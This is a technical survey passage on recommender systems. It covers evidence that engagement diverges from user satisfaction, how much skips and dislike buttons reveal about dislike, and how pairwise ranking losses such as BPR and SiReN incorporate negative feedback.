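Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, ran a direct test on MovieLens, a site where users mostly rate films. They randomly assigned 1,508 volunteers to six recommenders, about 250 to each, and tracked them for a month. Two of the recommenders used the same kind of model but were trained on different labels. One predicted the rating a user would give a film, and the other predicted whether the user would take a positive action, which meant rating the film at least four stars out of five, clicking through to its details or adding it to a wishlist. The researchers also counted negative actions, which were ratings of three and a half stars or fewer and clicks on "not interested".

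| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further pages of recommendations, per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Further-page views with a negative action | 17.5% | 33.0% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

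Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in satisfaction. Training on actions doubled the share of front-page views with a positive action, so an engineer who logged only positive actions would have seen a clear success. But it also multiplied the share with a negative action by 2.6.

Whether users were worse off is less clear. The satisfaction question got only about 60 responses per recommender, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference, and the average was slightly higher for the model trained on actions. Some of the negative actions were also mild, since a user who gives three stars to a film seen years ago isn't really objecting to finding it on a list. The extra browsing may be a better warning sign. Users who looked through more pages tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they weren't finding anything they wanted.

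A third recommender learned how to weight both predictions as input features, but it was still trained to predict whether the user took a positive action. It avoided most of the extra browsing, but 4.9% of its front-page views had a negative action, almost the same share as for the model trained on actions alone. Using predicted ratings as a feature did little to prevent negative actions when the training label didn't include them.

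### Carrying on with something unwanted

People also spend time on things they have already realised they don't want. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this tolerance in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, and distinguish it from hesitation, in which a user is still deciding. Of the people they surveyed, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation.

Two surveys run through CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the second survey, 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that their time had been wasted when they spent a long time on something that turned out not to interest them. And 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept recommending such things. These answers are direct evidence of dissatisfaction, but the questions were rather leading, and people who say they would leave a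 platform may not do so.

Zou and colleagues then looked for tolerance in public logs. On Taobao, a shopping site, they counted clicks after which users did not buy the product or add it to their cart or favourites. On Kuaishou, they measured how much of each video people watched. Users who made more of these clicks, or watched less of each video, were more likely to be less active the following week.

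The Taobao result may be partly an artefact. A user's total clicks include clicks without a follow-up, so a user with an unusually busy week will score high on both counts and will probably click less the week after, whatever they thought of the products. The definition for video is also very broad, because it counts any video watched for a smaller share of its length than the user's own average. Even a delighted user will watch many videos that meet this definition.

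The experiment by Zou and colleagues is more convincing. A Chinese video service with tens of millions of users had been training its ranking model to treat every click as a positive. The researchers relabelled clicks that led to less viewing than usual for that user. In one round of tests they treated these clicks as negatives, and in another they treated them as weak positives, giving them less weight the further viewing fell below the user's norm. Each test group had 80,000 users and ran for seven days. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67% in one round and 0.36% in the other, while the time users spent on videos fell.

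Time spent and return visits are both common proxies for satisfaction, but in this experiment time spent fell while return visits rose. Zou and colleagues think users had mostly been wasting the lost time. That is plausible, but they measured retention and did not ask users how they felt.

### Political posts and angry replies

The gap between engagement and satisfaction seems especially clear for political content. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They recruited 806 American users, whose browsers saved the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter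 to show them tweets like each one.

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-ranking algorithm to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much answers normally vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and politics is the subject where people are most likely to engage out of anger.

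This is one of the most direct comparisons available because users answered questions about individual items from both feeds. Its weaknesses are that the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and that they judged every tweet in turn, though they would normally scroll past many.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that satisfies its users better is therefore not necessarily better for public debate.

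In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the posts that X promotes with what users say they care about. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds from 715 American users and asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then ranked the values by how much they estimated each one increased the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the For You feed. They correlated this ranking with each user's own, so that 1 would mean the same order and −1 the opposite order.

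Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Part of the explanation may be that different kinds of engagement carry different information. The next table shows how well the posts people engaged with matched their values.

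| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts that didn't, presumably often to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts.

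The evidence for this loop is limited. The researchers had 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people, and if 6.8% were replies, the estimates for replies are based on about 65 events. The study is observational, and the researchers call for causal tests. It also measures values rather than satisfaction, and someone who cares most about kindness can still enjoy a post about ambition. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm fitted their values better than it did, so they may not have been dissatisfied with the mismatch.

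Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the explanation in a response that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. X had since given predicted replies fifteen times more weight on friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, Epstein and colleagues probably identified the mechanism correctly, but the feed has changed since they sampled it in 2024.

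Facebook has reported similar problems. Cunningham and colleagues quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". They also cite a 2020 internal analysis in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1% or 2%, got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than average. This resembles the case in which engagement is a reasonable guide across most of a catalogue but fails at the top, where users look most. However, these answers don't directly measure satisfaction, because users can enjoy a post they think is bad for the world.

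### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Evidence from platforms suggests that engagement is not a very bad guide to what people want, since users seem less happy with feeds ranked without it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop attended by eighteen people, who represented seven large platforms, three universities and one research institute, or had worked at an eighth platform. Participants from several platforms reported that they had kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less, and the effects lasted for months or years.

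The paper also lists public figures.

| Platform | Alternative feed | Effect compared with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (reported in 2018) | Partly chronological | Time spent down 3% after ten days and still falling |
| Facebook (2020) | Partly chronological | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram (2020) | Partly chronological | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
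| Twitter (group started in 2016) | Chronological | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These figures all measure time spent or posts seen, so the claim about retention rests on what the participants said about their own companies' experiments. There is no obvious reason to doubt them, but outsiders can't check the size of the effect because they don't have access to the data.

The comparison also tests more than engagement prediction, because the usual ranking at these companies includes many other terms, such as penalties for low-quality content. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Some users may have used the platforms less because the filters were weaker. The experiments also covered only people reading the feed, so they cannot show what would happen if everyone who posts stopped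 competing for engagement too.

An independent experiment found a smaller effect on use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who switched the other way, engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on wellbeing.

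That last result is weak evidence about satisfaction with the posts. Wellbeing depends on much more than a social media feed, and Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues also paid participants to stay on their assigned feed, so the experiment could not show who would otherwise have left.

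The chronological tests are good evidence that engagement ranking gives people more reason to use a platform than recency does, but weaker evidence about how much people like what they see. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw 38% fewer posts a day, yet the users Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations. The two numbers are in different units and come from different groups, but it is hard to treat the first as a measure of how much better people thought the algorithm's posts were.

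### How long a test has to run

Companies usually decide whether to launch a ranking change after a test of one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A test that short would have given the wrong answer in both of the long experiments described earlier. Facebook users whose ranking included fewer quality terms were more active only at first, and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time only temporarily.

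Teams also compare users who received their changes with a group who did not, typically over six to twelve months. A comparison of that length would have shown the recovery at YouTube, but it might have missed the reversal at Facebook, which happened sometime between the first month and the end of the second year.

YouTube had a similar experience in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that retention improved in the long run. But longer tests don't always reverse the initial result. The disadvantage of chronological feeds persisted for years, so the advantage of engagement ranking isn't just a novelty effect.

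None of these long experiments measured dissatisfaction directly. Facebook and YouTube changed how much low-quality content people saw, using their own classifiers and rules to define it, and then measured activity. Growing dissatisfaction is the natural explanation for the results, but the Facebook group lost several quality terms at once, and we can't tell from activity alone which of them mattered to users or why.

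A feed's quality can also improve without much change in how people feel about it. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post unusually often. Participants saw less toxic content, but weekly surveys found they enjoyed the platform about as much as before. This is good news for platforms that want to reduce toxicity, but it is also a reason to ask users how they feel rather than infer it from a quality score.

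### Asking about individual videos

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a large-scale survey that asks random users how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta compared the answers with the rules it had been using to infer interest. When the rules indicated that a video matched someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules also missed more than half of the videos that did match.

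Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers, using the main ranking model's predictions of user behaviour among its inputs. It gave videos with a high predicted score a modest boost and moved those with a low score down. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

The fall in low ratings is direct evidence that people were less dissatisfied, at least with how well videos matched their interests. The rise in engagement is evidence against a simple trade-off between engagement and satisfaction. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that maximises engagement perfectly can give its users no benefit. Meta's result suggests that real systems are some way from that maximum, so a better measure of what people want can improve both engagement and satisfaction. The result does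 not show that both would keep rising if the platform went on optimising.

Surveys of satisfaction with a whole platform are less useful for detecting such changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the effects of most ranking changes are too small to show up in these surveys. Even Facebook's large 2018 change, which favoured interactions between friends and family, increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. With about 60 answers per recommender, Zhao and colleagues could not realistically have detected an effect of that size.

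Another study from Meta, *Retentive Relevance*, suggests that predicting whether users are satisfied with a video is largely separate from predicting whether they return the next day. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected survey answers in 18 countries and added them to a model that predicted return from people's recent behaviour. Without survey answers, the model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left its accuracy unchanged, while adding answers about how likely people were to come back for similar posts raised it to 83%.

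Satisfaction may still affect retention despite this result. One video is a small part of anyone's day, and some people at the workshop thought "worth your time" was too low a standard to separate good videos from very good ones. But a platform that trains its recommender only on whether people return the next day would have little reason to learn which videos they thought were a waste of time.

Predicted answers to the question about returning did prove useful for ranking. When Bakhshi and colleagues used them in a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. A team that judged the change by retention alone would have seen a barely detectable gain and missed the much larger fall in negative feedback.

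## How much does a skip say about dislike?

Explicit rejections are rare, so a platform that wants to know what people disliked may turn to skips. But a skip only records that someone moved on. The more often a person skips videos they like or don't mind, the less strongly their skips suggest dislike.

Suppose an app shows someone 100 videos, of which they would like 10, feel neutral about 70 and dislike 20. They skip 20% of the videos they like, 70% of the neutral ones and 95% of the ones they dislike.

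| | Liked | Neutral | Disliked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 10 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| Skipped | 2 | 49 | 19 | 70 |
| Watched | 8 | 21 | 1 | 30 |

Only 19 of the 70 skips, or 27%, are of disliked videos. The user skips nearly everything they dislike, but neutral videos are so common that they account for most of the skips. A skip therefore raises our estimate of the chance of dislike only from 20% to 27%.

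Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows why the change is so small. The odds of dislike start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The user skips 95% of disliked videos and 64% of the others (51 out of 80), so a skip multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.64, or about 1.5. The new odds are about 0.37, a probability of 27%. If the user skipped only 30% of neutral videos, the probability would be 45%.

### Other reasons to move on

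A user who skips an item in a shop or a film catalogue may never have looked at it. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analysed the eye movements of 87 people choosing films from a page laid out like Netflix, with ten rows of fifteen films. People looked at the top-left film on 91% of screens, but at the fifth film in the sixth row on only 46%.

Position also seemed to affect whether people clicked on a film they had looked at. They clicked on 3.9% of the films they saw in second place in the top row, against 1.3% in the same place in the sixth row. Random row order should have kept film quality from causing this difference, but every participant saw the same 30 screens, so chance may have put some of the better films at the top. The difference between the two rows was statistically significant at two of the five positions the researchers compared.

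Participants had to pick exactly one film per screen, so they left the other 149 unclicked whether or not they liked them. Someone who would happily have watched ten of the films still had to skip nine, only because they preferred the one they picked.

Apps that play one video at a time avoid most of these problems, because the video fills the screen and starts by itself. But in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, a study of YouTube Shorts, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) point out that a short watch can mean that the user disliked the video, quickly got what they wanted from it, or was searching for something else. Users may also skip a video because they already know the content. In a small survey for *StoryNavi* (2024) about skipping within longer videos, 20 people said they skipped parts that didn't interest them and 17 said they skipped things they already knew. Someone who enjoys long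 interviews may also skip one when they have little time, such as while waiting for a bus.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, compared videos that people skipped with videos they watched at around the same time. The skipped and watched videos were usually in similar categories and often in the same narrow one, more often than when the researchers paired watched videos with random ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that people don't truly hate what they skip, and that a single aspect, such as the style, author or music, can put them off.

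The two videos are similar partly because the recommender selected both to suit the user. A football fan can also strongly dislike a particular football clip. The comparison is therefore good evidence that users who skip a video are rarely rejecting its whole topic, but weaker evidence of how they felt about the video itself.

### Impatient users and tired ones

People also differ in how readily they skip. Suppose two users have the same tastes as the one in the table. An impatient user skips 60% of liked videos, 90% of neutral ones and 99% of disliked ones, while a patient user skips 5%, 20% and 80%. Only 22% of the impatient user's skips are of disliked videos, compared with 52% of the patient user's. A system that gives every skip the same weight will overestimate how much the impatient user dislikes.

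Repeated skips are stronger evidence of dislike than a single skip. If the first user feels the same way about all of a creator's videos, and each skip is independent of the others, the chance that they dislike the creator's work rises from 27% after one skip to 42% after three and 57% after five. But a tired user's skips are not independent, so five in a row just before bed are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

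*GISTBench*, Meta's test of how well language models infer people's interests from their histories, can count an interest as verified despite a few skips. The interest needs enough positive evidence, such as two likes or three long watches, and no more than three skips or two dislikes. Someone who likes several cooking videos and skips three others still counts as interested in cooking. The benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.67 with what users say about their own interests, which supports the scoring as a whole but doesn't show that three is the right number of skips to allow.

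### What a dislike leaves out

Explicit negative feedback has almost the opposite problem. Suppose people press dislike on 2% of the videos they dislike and on 0.05% of the rest, whether by accident or for some other reason. If they dislike 20% of videos, 10,000 views produce 40 presses on disliked videos and 4 on others. Then 91% of presses reflect real dislike, but 1,960 disliked videos get no press.

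The absence of a press also means different things for different people. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the same problem with chatbots, where users often like an answer without copying it. They treat recorded feedback as the product of two hidden facts, whether the user has the opinion and whether they act on it. Applied to dislikes, with d as the chance that the user dislikes a video and a as the chance that they press the button if they do, this gives

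P(dislike | no press) = d(1 − a) / (1 − da)

If d is 20% and a user reports half of what they dislike, the chance that they disliked an item falls to 11% when they don't press the button. For a user who reports 2%, it falls only to 19.7%, so their silence provides almost no evidence.

The people who do use the buttons may not represent everyone else. In the Kuaishou logs De Toni and colleagues examined, most users flagged nothing, so a model trained on the flags would learn only from a minority. People used Facebook's "hide" button even more unevenly. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed because some people were using it like email* quotes a report in Slate that 5% of users did 85% of the hiding. Some of them hid nearly all posts, including ones they had liked, to mark them as read. Tas and Wang (2015) report in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”* that Facebook responded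 by giving "hide" less weight for these users only.

Even a sincere dislike doesn't identify what the user objected to. Someone who dislikes a cooking video may be tired of the topic, find the presenter irritating, object to the swearing, or have already seen three versions of the recipe that day. For *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (2025, AAAI 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues collected about 1,000 reasons that Tencent News users gave for disliking particular videos. In one case, the app showed a video of people barbecuing rabbits to a user whose interests included food, babies and animals. The user complained that it was cruel, so cutting back on food videos would have been the wrong response.

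Chen and colleagues sorted the reasons into three types:

- The video showed negative events, was vulgar or conflicted with the user's values.
- It failed to interest the user.
- It contained disturbing images.

They then counted every video that someone watched for less than 30% of its length as an implicit negative. GPT-4o, a language model, sorted these videos into the same three types, and people then checked the labels. None of the types covers bad timing, repetition or content the user already knew. The dataset is useful evidence about why people complain, but its labels for short watches therefore assume that each was a judgement on the content.

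The researchers also trained models to predict both kinds of feedback. Predictions that a video would draw a complaint were right 71% of the time, compared with 40% for predictions of a short watch. Noise in the skips probably explains some of this gap, but the tasks also differed. Predicting complaints meant picking out controversial videos from a mixture that included ordinary ones, while predicting short watches required judging how a particular user would react.

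### Making skips more informative

The simplest remedy is a time threshold, so that only early skips count as dislike. In *Dashlet* (2022), a study of video streaming, paid online workers made 29% of their swipes in the first fifth of a video and 42% in the last fifth. Late swipes mostly mean that the viewer is finished with the video, so excluding them removes many false signs of dislike. The right threshold depends on the video's length, however. Thirty per cent of a ten-second clip is three seconds, but 30% of a ten-minute video is three minutes, which may be long enough for viewers to find what they came for.

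A platform can also give each skip a confidence weight, so that it affects training less than a deliberate dislike. In the opening example, a natural weight is 0.27, the chance that the user disliked a skipped video. The 70 skips then add up to about 19 dislikes, which is the correct total, but all 70 videos get the same weight. The model needs more information about the circumstances of each skip to distinguish the videos the user disliked from the rest.

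Chang and colleagues use context features in a model with two parts. The first part predicts each reaction from the length of the video, the user's general habits and the session so far. The second part, which also has information about the video and how well it suits the user, learns to account for what the first part doesn't predict. The model adds the two parts' outputs as log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). If the first part predicts an 80% chance of a skip and the full model predicts 90%, the second part has added 0.8. If the first part predicts 20% and the full model predicts 60%, the second part has added 1.8. A skip is less likely in the second case, but the evidence against the video is stronger.

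The results suggest that skips contain a good deal of information about the video. Chang and colleagues measured predictions by PR-AUC, a score for how well a model finds a particular outcome, with a maximum of 1. For skips, the circumstances alone scored 0.18, the second part alone 0.50 and the two together 0.51. The second part also receives the information about circumstances, so the two aren't fully separate. In a 14-day test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. It replaced a whole stage of ranking and also learned from likes, dislikes and surveys, so the better treatment of skips may explain only part of the gain.

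Surveys can show how often a skip means dislike if they ask about skipped videos. Kuaishou asks users whether they are satisfied with a video, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views. Users answer fewer than 2% of those questions, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so that people have seen enough to judge, but this means the survey never covers the quickest skips.

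The people who answer may also be unrepresentative. If people in the opening example were twice as likely to answer after a video they disliked, the share of dislikes in a survey of the 70 skips would be 43% instead of 27%.

Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, deal with a related problem, which is how to choose negative examples when the user has given no response at all. They used data on nine business products and looked for rules describing customers who rarely buy a given product, such as those with low account balances and low direct deposits. A rule has to pass four tests:

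- Enough customers with a known outcome fit it.
- Those customers buy the product much less often than average, even after allowing for chance.
- The rule adds something to simpler versions of itself.
- The effect is specific to this product, and doesn't just pick out people who buy little of anything.

Rajpal and colleagues checked the rules on customers who had received an offer. Of the customers the rules selected, 94.9% had not bought the product within 30 days, compared with 79.5% of everyone in the test. The effect on recommendations was mixed. The method beat random sampling by 12.5% on PR-AUC with four negative examples for each positive one, but random sampling was slightly better with two. The method also did worse than random sampling on KuaiRec, a dataset that records the reactions of nearly all users to nearly all videos. It did better there when the researchers made positive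 examples very rare or hid most of them.

Rajpal and colleagues warn that their method "should not be interpreted as recovering a customer's unobserved dislike". A business with no employees may have no use for payroll software, but that doesn't mean the owner dislikes it.

### When every skip counts as a dislike

Ignoring skips loses information, but treating every skip as a dislike introduces errors. In the opening example, that rule correctly identifies 19 disliked videos but wrongly labels 51 others as disliked. It also misses the one disliked video that the user watched, so it makes 52 mistakes in total. A rule that never infers dislike makes only 20. Treating every skip as a dislike is better only if missing a dislike is at least 2.7 times as bad as wrongly inferring one.

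Pan and colleagues saw signs of this problem in real data. They took a standard model that predicts what people will watch next and added skipped videos to its randomly chosen negative examples. Even after carefully tuning the mixture, they found that adding skips could make the predictions worse. A likely reason is that skipped videos resemble the ones people enjoy, so lowering the scores of skipped videos can also lower the scores of enjoyable ones.

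Skips are more useful for ranking videos. In the opening example, ranking by the chance of a skip, lowest first, correctly puts liked videos first and disliked ones last. The order fails only when something else, such as length or position, affects skipping more for some videos than for others. Comparing one of the 30 watched videos with one of the 70 skipped ones is also fairly safe. The user prefers the watched video in 45% of these pairs, prefers the skipped one in only 4%, and feels the same about both in the rest. This supports treating a skip as a reason to rank a video somewhat lower, but not as a record that the user disliked it.

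## How does pairwise learning use a dislike or a skip?

Pairwise learning trains a recommender on comparisons between two items, such as a video a user watched and one they skipped. Its loss falls when the preferred item scores higher than the other, so the model only has to learn which item was better, not how bad the other was. But the best-known pairwise method hardly ever compares a liked item with a rejected one.

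### From a probability to a loss

That method is Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) designed it for logs that contain only positive signals, such as purchases. Engineers had usually labelled every item a user bought 1 and everything else 0. But the items labelled 0 include all the ones the system will later have to rank. A model flexible enough to fit these labels perfectly would score them all 0, and so could not rank them.

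BPR instead trains on triples (u, i, j), in which user u has interacted with item i but not with item j. It assumes that the user prefers i to j. It assumes nothing about two items that the user has interacted with, or about two that the user has not. The chance that the user prefers i depends on the difference between the two scores:

p(u prefers i to j) = σ(yᵢ − yⱼ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

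The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Rendle and colleagues then look for the parameters that are most probable given all the triples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the parameters given the preferences is proportional to the probability of the preferences given the parameters, multiplied by a prior (how plausible the parameters were to begin with). If users and pairs are independent, the probability of the preferences is the product of σ(yᵢ − yⱼ) over all triples. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, so its logarithm becomes a penalty on large parameters. Reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

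loss = −Σ ln σ(yᵢ − yⱼ) + λ‖Θ‖²

Here Θ stands for the parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Treating the pairs as independent is a simplifying assumption, because someone who prefers cooking to chess and chess to football will presumably also prefer cooking to football.

For each triple, the gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − σ(yᵢ − yⱼ), the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong order.

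| Score difference | Probability of the right order | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Training raises the score of i and lowers the score of j by the gradient size times the step size. If the model has a pair in the wrong order by 1 point, the scores change about six times as much as they would for a pair in the right order by 2 points. Training therefore changes scores most for the pairs that the model gets wrong.

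In this standard form, j can be any item without an interaction, so the disliked prank clip from the earlier session is no more likely to be picked as j than the chess clip the user never saw. If the log counts any viewing as an interaction, the prank clip becomes a preferred item. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that BPR is still a common basis for recommenders that learn from the network of links between users and items, and also describes every item outside the user's interactions as a negative.

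### Putting the rejected item into the pair

The simplest change is to let j be an item that the user saw and rejected. The table shows one training step on the same session, with all scores starting at 0 and a step size of 0.3.

| Clip | What happened | Score after pairing with chess | Score after pairing with prank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Clicked | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Prank | Disliked | 0 | −0.15 |
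| Chess | Never shown | −0.15 | 0 |

Now the dislike lowers the prank clip, and the chess clip stays where it was. Lowering that one clip may not achieve much, because current systems typically filter out disliked items permanently, as *CoNRec* points out. The benefit has to come from what the model learns about similar clips.

How much pairwise learning learns from a dislike or a skip depends on the other item in the pair. In a model that scores items by multiplying a user's vector by an item's vector, a BPR step moves the user's vector in the direction of the preferred item's vector minus the rejected item's, so anything the two items share cancels out. Suppose a user who loves cooking dislikes a cooking clip because the presenter shouts. Each clip has a 1 or a 0 for "cooking" and for "shouting", and the user's weights on both start at 0.

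| Liked clip in the pair | Change in weight on cooking | Change in weight on shouting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, calm presenter | 0 | −0.15 |
| Football, calm presenter | −0.15 | −0.15 |

If a user dislikes a cooking clip because of the shouting in it, pairing it with another cooking clip teaches the model that the user dislikes shouting. Pairing it with a football clip also teaches the model, wrongly, that the user dislikes cooking. DEERS, a 2018 system for online shopping, matches pairs by category, and this is a good reason to do so. But matching would be a mistake for a user who is tired of all cooking clips, because no pair of cooking clips can lower the weight on cooking.

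Pairing within a session has a similar advantage. Tiredness or impatience affects how a user treats everything in the session, and a factor that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. An impatient user who skips nearly everything therefore doesn't appear to hate nearly everything. However, a session in which the user skips every video produces no pairs, so its data is lost. If someone skips 70% of videos, and each skip is independent, this will happen in about 17% of their five-video sessions. Some of these will be the sessions with the worst recommendations.

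A longer window recovers some of this data and may give a truer picture of what a user dislikes. In *CoNRec*, the next item a user rejected matched one of their four main negative interests only 17% of the time, but using a week of rejections raised the coverage to 48%. Dislikes are still scarce, however. The average VK user has only one, which can be paired with each of their likes, but all these pairs rely on that one dislike.

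Search engines faced the problem of choosing pairs much earlier. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims proposed treating a clicked search result as better than the unclicked results above it. If someone clicks only the third result, it is paired with the first and second but not the fourth. People usually read from the top, so they have probably seen the results above the click but may not have seen those below it. In an app that shows one video at a time, clips skipped after the click can be used in the same way as those skipped before it. Every pair created by Joachims's rule puts a lower result above a higher one, so a model trained on these pairs alone could fit them all by reversing the existing ranking.

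### Grading the signals

Platforms record more than two kinds of response, and pairwise learning can use a ranking of these responses. In *Bayesian Personalized Ranking with Multi-Channel User Feedback*, Loni, Pagano and colleagues treat types of feedback, such as clicks and likes, as different levels of commitment and use them when sampling pairs. A video app could rank videos from best to worst as liked, clicked, skipped and disliked, which gives six kinds of pair.

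Pairs that include a dislike are more reliable than pairs of a watched and a skipped video, so they should get more weight. In the earlier example, a user who skips 70 of 100 videos prefers the watched video to the skipped one in 45% of pairs and the skipped one in 4%. If that user presses dislike at the rates assumed earlier, they prefer the skipped video to the disliked one in about 66% of pairs and the disliked one in about 3%. Engineers also need a rule for conflicting signals, because a clip that someone watched to the end and then disliked would otherwise rank both near the top and at the bottom.

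Never-shown items are harder to place. *Sampler Design for Bayesian Personalized Ranking by Leveraging View Data* (2018) ranks products in online shops by putting purchased ones above those the customer only viewed, and viewed ones above those the customer never opened. This order makes sense there because opening a product's page shows some interest.

*SiReN* (2021) extends this idea to items with low ratings. For a highly rated item, its loss is the usual −ln σ(yᵢ − yⱼ), where j is an unobserved item. For an item with a low rating, it is −ln σ(2yᵢ − yⱼ). If the unobserved item scores 1, a five-star book should score more than 1, but a two-star book only has to score more than 0.5. Each training step still raises the two-star book's score. On Amazon book ratings, SiReN's ranking quality was 29% higher than that of LightGCN, a similar model trained without the low ratings. The test counted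 only whether the models found books that people rated four or five stars, so recommending a book the user hated lowered a model's result no more than recommending one they had never rated.

The assumption behind SiReN fits a feed poorly. A reader chooses a book before rating it, but a video app chooses the next clip for the user, so a disliked clip is no sign of earlier interest. People are probably indifferent to most clips they have never seen, so a disliked clip would rank below those. A skipped clip is harder to rank against unseen clips, because the recommender picked it to suit the user and it may well be better than a random clip from the catalogue. A cautious order for a feed would put liked clips first, then clicked clips, then skipped and never-shown clips without ranking one against the other, and disliked clips last.

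Kim, Hwang and Park (2026), in *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, tested whether six recommenders that train on negative feedback, including SiReN, rank liked items above disliked ones. On four of five datasets, a model scored a liked item above a disliked one between 46% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the fifth, KuaiRec, the figure ranged from 17% to 92%.

The loss may be partly responsible. Kim and colleagues give a typical one, from a model called SIGformer, which compares both liked and disliked items with an unobserved item j:

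- for a liked item i: −ln σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)
- for a disliked item i: −ln σ(β(yᵢ − yⱼ)), with β between −1 and 1

A negative β pushes disliked items below unobserved ones, while a positive β, as in SiReN, pushes them above. Neither term directly compares a liked item with a disliked one. On KuaiRec, where Kim and colleagues used a β of −0.2, SIGformer ordered 89% of the pairs correctly. This result is suggestive at most, because KuaiRec has six negative interactions for every positive one and two of the other models did about as well.

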